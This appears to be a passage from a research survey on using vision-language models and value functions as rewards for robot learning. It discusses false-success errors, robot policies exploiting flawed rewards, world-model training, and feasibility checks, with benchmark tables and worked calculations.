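But a judge's errors usually have a cause, and training can make that cause more common. Suppose a robot is learning to put a mug on a shelf. The judge's only error is accepting attempts that end with the gripper holding the mug just in front of the shelf, because the camera doesn't show the gap. At first 5% of attempts succeed and 2% end this way, so the judge wrongly accepts about 2% of failures. Holding the mug in front of the shelf is easier than setting it down, so after training perhaps 10% of attempts succeed and 60% end in front of the shelf. The same judge now accepts 67% of failures, and only one in seven of its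 rewards goes to a success.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on training language models with automatic checkers, likewise concludes that a policy can exploit a checker's systematic false successes if it can reach whatever triggers them. In one experiment with mathematics problems, training collapsed in five of ten runs after the policy discovered such a flaw. Empty answers made up 88% of those the judge wrongly accepted.

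### RoboReward

In January 2026, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested how well 22 VLMs score real robots. Each model received an instruction and a video of an attempt, and rated the result from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task complete). The test used 2,831 attempts with scores that people had verified. The error is the average distance between the model's score r̂ and the verified score r:

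error = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|.

A model that is always one level off has an error of 1. The last column of the table covers only attempts from RoboArena, a collection of policy evaluations in which the failures happened naturally.

| Model | Error on all attempts | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
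| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Lee and colleagues made the two RoboReward models by further training versions of Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 scored examples. Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers used them to create examples of failure. One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows no success if the new instruction is to clean the pot, and partial progress if it is to put the pepper on a shelf. The other method cuts a successful video off before the robot finishes.

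Removing these constructed failures from the training data raised the 4B model's error from 0.845 to 1.450, and removing only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. But on RoboArena, the model did about as well without any constructed failures (0.797) as with them (0.806). All versions had trained on RoboArena's own failures, so the constructed ones may have added little about that robot. However, most of the other test failures were made with the same methods as the training failures, a limitation that also applied to CureWM. The constructed failures clearly train a model to compare the video with the instruction and to detect unfinished tasks, but it is less clear that they train it to detect a slipping mug.

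Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks, and ran 20 test trials for each result. For comparison, a person provided the reward in one condition.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

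RoboReward closed much of the gap to human rewards, although the robot started at success rates where the base-rate problem is severe. With ER 1.5, the robot succeeded in one more trial of the monkey task than before. The model with the smaller error on the benchmark was also the better reward. This agrees with an earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues on three simulated tasks, in which a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the performance of the policies trained on it.

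That correlation is encouraging, but it came from one original model and several versions of it at different stages of training. These models probably made similar kinds of mistakes and differed mainly in how many they made. Two unrelated models can have the same average error even if a robot can easily exploit the mistakes of only one of them. The measure also treats a score of 5 for a failed attempt and a score of 1 for a successful one as equally bad, but a false success is the more dangerous error when failures are common.

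### Why a general model can outscore one trained for robots

GPT-5 mini, a general model, had a smaller error than ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for embodied reasoning, including estimating progress. Robot data can still help models judge robots. Training on scored attempts cut the error of Qwen3-VL 8B from 0.892 to 0.665. Whether the data include reliably scored failures probably matters more than whether they show robots. GPT-5 mini also did better than the larger GPT-5, so general ability doesn't fully explain the ranking either. In Google's own tests, its newer ER 2 recognised success better than general models did, so ER 1.5's result may be a poor guide to ER 2's performance.

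FailBench, the benchmark by Navasardyan and colleagues, shows how poorly specialised training can transfer. Three-quarters of its failures happened naturally, and they come from many laboratories. RoboReward 8B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.62, while the general model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reached 0.69. All five models built to detect robot failures scored below their own base models and below every general model except the smallest. In one set of 30 failed attempts, RoboReward 8B recognised none as failures, while Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, recognised 40%.

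Some of RoboReward's drop may come from the change in answer format, since it was trained to give scores from 1 to 5 and FailBench requires a yes or no. But the drop also suggests that the training helped most with recordings like those in the training set. Even the best model's accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the source of the recordings. An engineer who wants to use one of these models as a reward would learn more from testing it on a hundred labelled attempts by their own robot than from the model's place in a ranking.

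Combining judges helped only slightly in FailBench, even though the models mostly made different mistakes. A majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone in the same test, and the vote scored only 0.55 on assembly tasks. More reasoning didn't remove the bias towards success, and the models tended to reason at greater length when they were wrong.

### Robometer and the value of failed attempts

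In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. The recordings include many failed attempts, which are hard to use because nobody has labelled how far the robot had got at each moment. For a successful demonstration, a developer can let progress rise from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, but in a failed attempt the robot might get halfway, drop the object and start again.

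Robometer therefore also learns from comparisons, which don't require anyone to give a failed attempt a numerical score. During training, it receives two attempts with one instruction and predicts which did better. A demonstration should rank above a failed attempt at the same task, and a video played forwards should rank above one in which the robot appears to undo its work.

Liang and colleagues used recordings from scenes that were not in the model's training data to test the effect of each ingredient. In the table, "progress" is the correlation between the model's scores and time in successful videos. "Ranking" measures how well the model orders failed, partly successful and successful attempts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no agreement with the correct order. "Gap" is the average final score for successes minus the average for failures.

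| Training | Progress | Ranking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful attempts only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column hardly changes, even though the last model is far better at judging failure than the first model. A score that just rose with time would do very well on that measure, so a test that uses only successful videos can't show whether a model will make a good reward.

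On a real robot arm, Robometer's rewards raised a VLA's success rate at putting a bowl on a table from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes, while RoboReward 4B's rewards raised it to 55%. In a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, Robometer's rewards raised success from 20% to 70%, and RoboReward's left it at 20%. Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. They used the 4B model, which had a larger error than the 8B model on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, so the 8B model might have done better.

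### Tests of newer models

General models have since caught up. In *D&A* (November 2026), Memmel, Yin and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 had an error of 0.66 on the RoboReward benchmark, about the same as RoboReward 8B. With a better procedure, GPT-6 Astra had an error of 0.63. It also scored 0.714 on Robometer's test of unfamiliar scenes, where Robometer itself scored 0.648.

The procedure addresses what Memmel and colleagues call confirmation bias. They asked GPT-5.3 to reward a robot for unfolding a shirt and gave it a video of a robot folding one. Without pointing out the mismatch, the model wrote a program that gave a higher reward the more the picture changed from one frame to the next, so any movement would have earned some reward. In D&A, a VLM that is given a list of the objects in the scene, but not the task, first describes what the robot did. A separate query then defines what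 success would look like and scores the description against it. In three real-robot experiments, policies trained with these rewards did better than those trained with the alternatives. The method can stop a model from assuming success, but it can't recover a detail that the description left out, such as whether a peg is fully seated.

Even a model with good average scores can respond badly when something goes wrong partway through a task. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models and general models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, on 2,792 recordings of two-armed robots. In some recordings, the robot makes the same kind of mistake and then corrects it, tries and fails to correct it, or carries on regardless. Models that tracked forward progress well could still respond poorly when the robot undid its work, and even strong models had difficulty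 recognising a successful recovery. If a score rises when the robot picks up a block but doesn't fall when it drops the block, the robot can get more reward by repeatedly dropping the block and picking it up than by finishing the task.

### Policies that exploit a visual reward

Researchers have observed this kind of exploitation in several experiments. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a VLM's yes-or-no verdicts as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The VLM tended to label the task a success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut.

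Their remedy is to rewrite the instruction before training begins. A second VLM proposes new wordings, and the system tests each one on clips from a few labelled demonstrations, keeping the wording with the highest value of

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted.

The weight is small because a false success is much worse than a false failure. But this means a wording that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so Gumbsch and colleagues repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result. The new wordings reduced false successes and led to better policies, both in simulation and on a real arm that learned to put a lid on a pot.

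In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which robots began with random movements and had no demonstrations. Robots trained with rewards from GPT-5 succeeded at least half the time on seven of the 40 tasks, and those trained with rewards from Gemini 3 Pro did so on five. Most of the failures were due to exploitation, where predicted progress was high but true progress was low. With rewards from SOLE-R1, a model they trained on good and bad attempts, robots reached the same success rate on 24 tasks. When SOLE-R1 failed, its rewards were more often too flat or noisy to learn from, which wastes time but doesn't teach the wrong behaviour. A version trained only on expert recordings was much easier to exploit, because it gave high scores to scenes that merely looked close to the goal.

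In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a form of exploitation that is easier to miss than a robot that never succeeds. They trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward, and then ran the policies on a real arm. Another group of policies learned from the simulator's record of how far that drawer had opened. Each row of the table shows the results of 120 real trials.

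| Reward during training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened another drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The success rate went up with Robometer's rewards, so training appeared to work. But the robot also became nearly three times as likely to open the wrong drawer. RoboReward 8B had a similar effect in simulation.

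Robometer had passed the usual test beforehand. On attempts by the untrained policy, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850. The average hid a weakness, because most of those failures were attempts in which little happened, and Robometer easily told these from successes. Only 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer, and for them the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

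0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

### Predicting which failures will grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for an idealised form of training, which maximises the reward but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. If p₀(τ) is the original probability of an attempt τ and r(τ) its reward, the probability after training is

p(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β),

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimisation. Under weak optimisation, any outcome whose average reward is above the overall average becomes more common. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

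Before training in simulation, Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Both outcomes had rewards well above average, so training should have made both more common. To estimate by how much, we give every attempt the average reward of its group, which is about 0.18 for the remaining failures, and set β to 0.5. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. In the simulated training runs, they rose to 27% and 25%. We chose β ourselves, so the sizes of the estimated increases are only illustrative, but both outcomes grow at first whatever the value of β.

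Engineers can also use the formula before training to check whether a failure is likely to become more common. They collect attempts from the untrained policy, label the outcomes, and compare the failure's average reward with the average for the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues found that the check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube and sometimes stacked a similar one instead. The researchers predicted that this error would become more common in one of three arrangements. It rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

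The check needs a few hundred labelled attempts, while a single training run used about 5,000. Its main weakness is that it covers only failures someone has thought of, or at least seen, before training. If the robot found a new way to fool the judge halfway through training, the check would miss it.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't mention to its original place, rendered the images again, and scored the new images with Robometer. The robot then no longer got credit for opening the wrong drawer. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the right drawer in 18.3% of trials and failed by opening a different one in 10.8%.

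Opening the wrong drawer is a mistake about the instruction, not about what the robot can do. But the formula depends only on the scores, so it also applies to a loose grip that looks firm or a plug that rests on a socket without going in. These failures look like progress and are also likely to score above average.

### Rewards for imagined attempts

Some researchers train the policy inside a video world model and have a VLM judge the generated videos. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), for example, GPT-4o gives each video a reward of 0 or 1. Its prompt includes a warning that the video may contain artifacts.

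Either model can now cause a false success. Suppose the world model shows success for 90% of actions that would work and 20% of those that would fail. As in the first example, the VLM accepts 90% of videos that show success and 10% of videos that show failure. An action that would work then gets the reward with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and one that would fail gets it with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If 5% of the actions would work, only 14% of the rewards go to them, compared with 32% when the same VLM judged real attempts. A perfect VLM would not solve the problem, because it would still accept videos in which the world model wrongly shows success.

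Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, give an example in which the world model shows a robot grasping an object but the real grasp fails. They give two reasons such errors get worse during training. The world model predicts each stretch of video from its own earlier output, so small mistakes accumulate. The policy also changes as it learns, so its actions increasingly differ from those in the world model's training data. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) adds that world models are particularly imprecise about attempts that nearly succeed, which are the attempts a half-trained robot makes most often.

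Jiang and colleagues limit the effect of the world model's errors by starting some imagined attempts just before the difficult moment, so that fewer errors build up, and by retraining the model once on attempts by the improved policy. On simulated LIBERO tasks, a VLA trained on one demonstration per task succeeded 40.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning directly on 2,500 further attempts per set of tasks raised this to 44.6%, while building a world model from the same number of attempts and practising inside it raised it to 69.5%. Imagined practice can substantially improve a policy even when the world model is imperfect.

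How much a policy gains from practice in a world model depends on how accurate the model's predictions are. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) compared several world models, using the same VLM as the judge. On one set of tasks, practice in the least accurate model improved the policy by 0.8 percentage points, and practice in the most accurate model improved it by 33.4. On another set, the VLM's poor judgments limited the gain.

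Other projects make the reward more conservative. *VLAW* (2026) found that a VLM's plain yes-or-no answers were too optimistic, so it counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. *HaWMPO* (2026) adjusts the reward according to how unreliable the generated video appears to be. A high threshold helps when the judge is unsure, but not when a convincing video shows something that wouldn't actually happen.

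### Using a world model's prediction as the reward

Researchers can also calculate a reward from a world model's prediction without using a VLM. In *PAVXploreRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (July 2026) did this to train another world model, a video generator, rather than a robot. They wanted it to predict the results of unusual actions, for which no recordings exist. So they altered recorded actions, for instance by shifting their timing or making the movements up to 15% larger or smaller, and used V-JEPA 2 to check the generated videos.

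The reward is higher the closer the generated video's representation comes to the one that V-JEPA 2 predicts for the actions A:

r(A) = −‖representation of the video − predicted representation given A‖₁.

This reward turned out to favour sharp videos in which nothing moved. Wang and colleagues corrected it by also comparing the video with V-JEPA 2's prediction for no action at all, A₀, and subtracting most of that score:

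corrected reward = r(A) − 0.8 × r(A₀).

Suppose a video with the right movement scores −0.50 for the real action and −0.70 for no action, while a still video scores −0.48 and −0.40. The uncorrected reward is higher for the still video, but the corrected reward is higher for the moving one (0.06 versus −0.16). The researchers had to find and close this loophole by hand, even though the reward was based on predicted physics.

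After this training, the generated videos matched real recordings more closely. Wang and colleagues also ran two VLAs on five tasks, both on a real robot and in the generated videos. Their model overestimated the VLAs' success less than Ctrl-World did, which is an improvement for anyone who wants to use such a model in place of a robot.

For the altered actions, the reward measures only whether two models agree, so finding an error they share requires real outcomes. Using the same kind of score to train a policy would be even riskier, because training could favor actions for which the prediction is wrong.

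### When recognising success is enough

When a robot learns from real attempts, the judge doesn't need to predict feasibility. It only has to recognise the outcome, which already reflects the robot's body, its skills and the state of the room. An arm too weak to lift a full box never earns the reward for lifting one, even if the judge has no information about the arm. This works for tasks such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a table, where the final scene shows the result and the judge can distinguish the right object from the wrong one. If success depends on contact that the camera can't show, a force sensor would probably help more than a better prediction.

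The situation is different when the judge scores a plan. Suppose engineers train a language model to plan by having a VLM rate its proposals, and nobody carries them out. The robot never tries and fails to "fetch the vacuum cleaner," so nothing corrects a high rating for that plan. Training then makes the plans more plausible to the VLM, whether or not the robot could execute them. A useful reward has to include an estimate of whether this robot would succeed. Imagined attempts also need this estimate, but there the world model supplies it and the VLM only identifies the result.

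A robot also needs a prediction when failure would break something, such as a glass, because judging the outcome afterwards is too late to prevent it. It needs one partway through a task too. A robot that has carried a mug 90% of the way with a loosening grip may have only a 30% chance of finishing. A progress score can still speed up learning, but the robot should use its chance of success, which a value function estimates, to decide whether to put the mug down and grip it again.

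Predictions are also harder to audit. An engineer can check a success detector by watching samples of the attempts it accepted and rejected. A plan rejected before it is tried leaves no recording, so the only way to find out whether it would have worked is to have the robot try it.

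## Learning from a robot's own attempts, physical measurement and explicit constraints

Some researchers hold that robots have to learn feasibility from outcomes or measure it, because captions, images and demonstrations leave too much out. Their methods address different sources of error. A record of a robot's own successes and failures can show how often an action will work for that robot, while sensors and 3D geometry provide facts about the scene. Explicit constraints add rules about the body or the task that a model might not learn, or might not apply, by itself.

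### What a value function learns

As in SayCan, a value function trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure estimates the probability of success. For a robot that follows policy π from state s,

V^π(s) = Pr(success | s, g, e, π).

This is the definition of feasibility. The usual notation omits the goal g and the embodiment e because they stay fixed while the robot collects data.

Suppose a robot has carried a mug with a loosening grip in ten attempts that looked alike, and three of them ended with the mug on the shelf. Training looks for the prediction v with the smallest squared error,

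3(1 − v)² + 7v²,

which is v = 0.3, the share that succeeded. A worn finger pad or a slow controller would reduce the number of successes and therefore the estimate, even if nobody had noticed the problem. No description of the robot needs to mention it. But the value function can't distinguish states that look the same to it, so for the closed box that may be empty or full it would still predict 0.5.

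Value functions also help to identify which action caused a failure. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), which studies agents in text environments, defines an action's advantage as the expected change in value that it causes:

A(s, a) = E[V(s′) | s, a] − V(s),

where s′ is the next state. If a poor grasp lowers the chance of finishing from 0.8 to 0.3, its advantage is −0.5, although nothing has fallen yet. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up the portafilter of an espresso machine, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle. The robot then struggles to insert it, but the mistake was in the grasp.

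### Practising laundry, boxes and espresso

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used a value function to improve a VLA from Physical Intelligence. They repeat these steps for each task:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. An expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. The value function trains on all the attempts so far.
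3. The value function estimates the advantage of each recorded action. Actions above a threshold get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative".
4. The policy trains on every action together with its label. When the robot works, its prompt asks for positive actions.

The policy can therefore learn from bad attempts without copying them. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a failed attempt adds a large penalty at the end, so the value function reflects both how long the robot will take and whether it will succeed. Its predictions lie between −1 and 0. Suppose failure counts as −1 and success would take another 20% of the maximum time. A 90% chance of success then has a value of 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.28, the same as a certain success that takes 28% of the maximum time. This value is a sensible basis for choosing actions, but it isn't enough to work out the robot's chance of success.

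The robots folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to avoid a specific mistake from the outcomes of its own attempts.

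How the policy learned from the data also mattered. Amin and colleagues used the same robot data to train policies with two other reinforcement learning methods, and both policies completed far fewer T-shirts and shorts per hour. One of these methods used advantages from the same kind of value function, so a good value estimate doesn't guarantee a good policy.

People still had to label the outcomes and reset the scene. A VLM could label the outcomes, but the value function would then learn how often the VLM accepts attempts. With the judge that accepted 140 of 1,000 attempts when only 50 had succeeded, the value function would learn a value of 0.14 instead of 0.05.

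A value function or similar critic can also choose between actions without changing the policy. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), a critic that compared predicted images improved success in cluttered and difficult settings by 10 percentage points for picking up Lego bricks and 4 points for placing them in a bowl. The paper concludes that a critic must learn what failures look like as well as how to recognise progress in successful demonstrations. RoboReward used constructed failures for the same purpose.

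### When the policy or the body changes

A value function estimates how well the policy that produced its training data performs. If a robot succeeded in 40% of 600 early attempts and 80% of 300 later ones, a value function trained on all of them would predict 53% on average, well below the current policy's 80%. Amin and colleagues retrain their value function after each round, but the pooled data also include human demonstrations and attempts by earlier policies, so some of this lag remains.

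*Value as Memory* (2026) likewise warns that a value function can become out of date between updates, so it updates the function continually as the robot works. It also gives the value to the policy as an input, which can help the policy distinguish between two moments that look the same but come before and after an important step in the task.

Task length can also cause errors. *SeeQ* (2026) notes that when the only reward comes at the end, a common training method can work well on short tasks but produce estimates close to zero on very long ones. An engineer who read those estimates as measures of feasibility would conclude that the robot could hardly ever finish a long task. Testing only on good demonstrations may not reveal such problems, and *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) criticises common measures of value functions for relying mainly on such demonstrations.

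A new body is a bigger change than a new policy. *Shape Your Body* (2026) searches for better robot designs using a value function trained on many robot bodies. The value function's predictions matched real returns until the changes were about two to five times as large as those the search had chosen, depending on the robot. The search could also exploit errors in the value function, much as a policy exploits a flawed reward. When a strong constraint limited how much the designs could change, real returns rose along with predicted ones on all three robots. Past outcomes can give some information about a modified body, but a robot with a different gripper needs at least some new attempts to check the estimates.

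### Measuring what a video shows

Some errors have little to do with the robot's abilities. The decisive event is visible, but the model misses it because it lasts only a moment or occupies a small part of the image. *RoboProbe*, from November 2026, combines a VLM with software that tracks objects and reconstructs their positions in three dimensions. It looks for five kinds of impossible event in generated robot videos:

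- An object moves before the robot touches it.
- An object appears from nowhere, vanishes or duplicates.
- An object passes through a solid surface.
- A rigid part of the robot bends or stretches.
- A rigid object changes shape.

To check a robot's arm, the software finds the rotation R and shift T that best carry the points x of one rigid link from an early frame to a later one. For each point it then calculates

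‖Rx + T − x′‖ / L,

where x′ is the point's later position and L is the length of the link. A rigid link should give values near zero. If a point on a 30 cm link ends up 3 cm from where a rigid movement would put it, the value is 0.1.

The VLM has a larger role in the check for solid surfaces. Software reconstructs the moving object and the surface, then finds frames in which the object seems to be on both sides of the surface or disappears behind it before clearing its edge. Gemini 4 Argon examines those frames, along with earlier normal ones, and estimates the probability that the object passed through the surface.

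The benchmark contains 761 generated videos that people labelled and 130 real ones. The table compares RoboProbe with Gemini 4 Argon, which received 16 evenly spaced frames. It also shows how often each method wrongly flagged a real video.

| Impossible event | AUROC, Gemini | AUROC, RoboProbe | Real videos flagged, Gemini | Real videos flagged, RoboProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement without contact | 0.800 | 0.889 | 8.5% | 17.7% |
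| Appearing or vanishing | 0.919 | 0.957 | 0.8% | 12.3% |
| Passing through a surface | 0.781 | 0.894 | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| Robot changes shape | 0.795 | 0.851 | 15.7% | 12.6% |
| Object changes shape | 0.843 | 0.881 | 13.4% | 8.4% |
| Average | 0.828 | 0.894 | 8.4% | 12.2% |

The result for solid surfaces is the most informative, because both methods used the same Gemini model and the same basic prompt. Choosing the frames by geometry raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.894 with no further training. Evidently, Gemini could already recognise many of these events when given the right frames. The advantage was smaller on MiraBench's own videos and labels, where RoboProbe scored 0.787 and Gemini 0.736.

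False alarms would be a problem if an engineer used all five checks to set a reward. Each check flags between 8% and 18% of real videos. If their errors were independent, 48% of real videos would fail at least one check. The errors probably overlap, but the total can't be lower than 17.7%, the rate for the contact check alone. The cutoffs also came from the same videos used for the test. With those cutoffs, the surface check flagged 29.7% of videos from one version of Cosmos 3, but people found the problem in only 10.5%, so almost two-thirds of its alarms must have been false.

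RoboProbe is still useful for auditing because it reports when the event seems to occur, so an engineer can look at that moment instead of watching the whole video. The frame it reported was typically within half a frame to seven frames of the one a person marked, depending on the kind of event. But the five checks measure plausibility, so a realistic video that shows the wrong outcome for the action could pass all of them.

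### Touch, force and simulation

Better analysis of a video can't recover the weight of a closed box. A robot could instead pull gently on the box and measure the force. Suppose again that half of all boxes are full and that the robot can lift 95% of empty boxes and 5% of full ones. If the sensor reads "heavy" for 90% of full boxes and 10% of empty ones, a "heavy" reading means a 90% chance that the box is full. The robot's chance of lifting it is then

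0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14,

and after a "light" reading it is 0.86. Without the sensor, both estimates would be 0.5. The test pull takes time and could spill an open container, but it is much safer than a full lift.

ViTacPhys combines vision and touch to estimate mass and friction with high accuracy, which shows that sensors can supply such facts. But a policy with access to them won't necessarily act on them, since even ForceVLA, which has a force sensor, rarely succeeded in PhyDEX's most varied scenes. Comparing one judge's feasibility estimates with and without touch readings, on the same attempts, would show more directly how much touch improves them.

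Simulators can provide outcomes when real attempts would be slow or dangerous. For the humanoid that pushes obstacles, a correction learned from simulated pushes improved the VLM's ranking of real objects. The correction could add information about that robot and its controller, but it still depended on the VLM's estimates of each object's mass and friction.

Researchers also check generated videos by extracting the robot's movements and running them in a simulator to see whether the task succeeds. *RoboProbe* points out that this works only for scenes the simulator supports. A run may also fail because the software extracted the movements incorrectly, especially if the robot changes shape in the video.

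### Penalising collisions during training

The usual imitation objective doesn't distinguish a small error in open space from an equally small error that hits an obstacle. Wei, Wu and Haghbayan (2026), in *Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?*, added a penalty for getting too close. Their program calculates where each selected part of the arm would be after a predicted movement, and its distance d from the obstacle's surface. The penalty is the average of

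(δ − d)²

over all cases in which d is less than a safety margin δ. With their usual margin of 10 cm, a part 4 cm from the obstacle adds 0.06² = 0.0036 and one that touches it adds 0.01. Parts more than 10 cm away add nothing. The full objective is

L = imitation error + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the penalty's weight. The program needs the obstacle's exact position only during training. Afterwards the robot relies on its cameras and the instruction.

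Wei and colleagues tested this in simulation by having a robot arm reach towards one cube while avoiding another. An attempt counted as a safe success if the hand ended within 10 cm of the target and the arm always stayed more than 2 cm from the obstacle. The table shows results after they moved the obstacle to a substantially different place.

| Demonstrations | Imitation only | With the penalty |
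|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.25% | 29.00% |
| 80 | 13.50% | 23.25% |
| 120 | 19.00% | 23.00% |

With 40 demonstrations, the penalty also brought the hand closer to the target, so the robot hadn't simply become more cautious. Widening the margin δ to 15 cm and raising the weight λ to 4 did make it too cautious. The arm came within 2 cm of the obstacle in 12.75% of attempts, compared with 30.25% at the usual settings, but safe success fell to 18.25%.

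The gain shrinks from about 21 points to 4 as demonstrations increase, and at 120 demonstrations the uncertainty is larger than the gain. Even the best policy in the table fails most of the time. The penalty gives the policy some information about the shape of the robot's arm, but none about grip, weight or whether the robot can reach the target.

### Checking actions during execution

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysReflect-VLA*, instead check actions while the robot is working. The VLA proposes several short movements. For each one, a forward model predicts the next state, and an inverse model works backwards from the predicted change to the action that would have caused it. The check adds up the squared differences between the proposed actions a and the reconstructed actions â:

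E = Σ ‖a − â‖².

The robot carries out the proposal with the lowest score. If the real result differs too much from the prediction, another model writes advice, such as using less force, and adds it to the instruction.

The system's tests covered five real tasks, including opening lids and fitting parts together, with 100 attempts per task. Average success rose from 74.2% to 79.6% with OpenVLA, and from 82.0% to 85.0% with a stronger version of that model. With 500 attempts per system, chance could easily explain the 3-point gain. The training also adjusts the VLA itself, so the gains may not come entirely from the check.

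One variant trained the forward and inverse models without requiring them to agree. With the same check during execution, it averaged 70.2% success and did worse than plain OpenVLA on all five tasks. A poor feasibility check can therefore be worse than having no check, because it replaces reasonable actions with bad ones.

The two models can also agree on an action that isn't feasible. Suppose the forward model wrongly predicts that closing the gripper 2 cm to the left of the handle will lift the mug. If the inverse model correctly recovers "close 2 cm to the left" from that prediction, the score is zero and the action passes. Comparing the prediction with the real result can expose the error, but only after the gripper has closed and missed the handle.

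### Listing an action's preconditions

Many infeasible actions fail because an earlier step is missing. A robot can't put a cup in a closed cabinet, for example. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *VIDEAS*, trained language models to list the conditions that an action requires, check each one against a written description of the scene, and predict what the action will change. The model calls an action feasible only if every condition c₁, …, cₙ holds:

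feasible = c₁ and c₂ and … and cₙ.

The training data came from 1,078 robot demonstrations. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the conditions and effects of each step, and a program simulated the steps in text. Since the real robot had succeeded, a verdict of "infeasible" meant that Gemini's description was wrong and had to be regenerated. To create failures, Wang and colleagues removed a step that a later one depended on, such as opening the cabinet. The simulation then had to stop at the later step.

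They tested the models on 75 robot programs, a third of which contained steps with unmet conditions. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Training | Programs with unmet conditions | All programs |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 52.0% |
| Without failed sequences | 48% | 77.3% |
| Without the text simulation's checks | 52% | 72.0% |
| Full method | 96% | 94.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which supplied the original descriptions, scored 84.0% overall. Training only on successes made Qwen worse at detecting unmet conditions, because it learned to predict that every action would work. Failed sequences made up only 2,400 of about 34,000 training examples but doubled accuracy on these programs. Each figure in the middle column comes from only 25 programs, but the other two models that Wang and colleagues trained showed the same pattern.

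These tests use only text, so they show that a model can track which steps must come first, but they don't show that it can judge a grip. The lists of conditions can also be incomplete. In one example, the list for placing a scouring pad on a counter included holding the pad but omitted being able to reach the counter.

Even a complete list of necessary conditions doesn't determine the chance of success. If C means that all of them hold, then

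Pr(success) = Pr(C) × Pr(success | C).

A model like this one can help estimate Pr(C). Estimating the other factor requires knowing how often the robot succeeds when nothing obvious is in the way. For example, a robot hand screwed in a light bulb in only 36% of attempts, even though it presumably had the bulb, the lamp and a clear path to both.

### Letting a judge withhold a reward

After all these measurements and checks, a judge will still be unsure about some attempts. It could withhold the reward for those, provided that its uncertainty is reliable. A judge is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies:

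Pr(success | score = q) = q.

If a calibrated judge rewards only attempts that it scores at least 0.8, then on average at least 80% of the rewarded attempts succeeded. A high AUROC does not guarantee this. The reliability of VLAW's rule of requiring a probability above 0.8 therefore depends on how well the VLM is calibrated.

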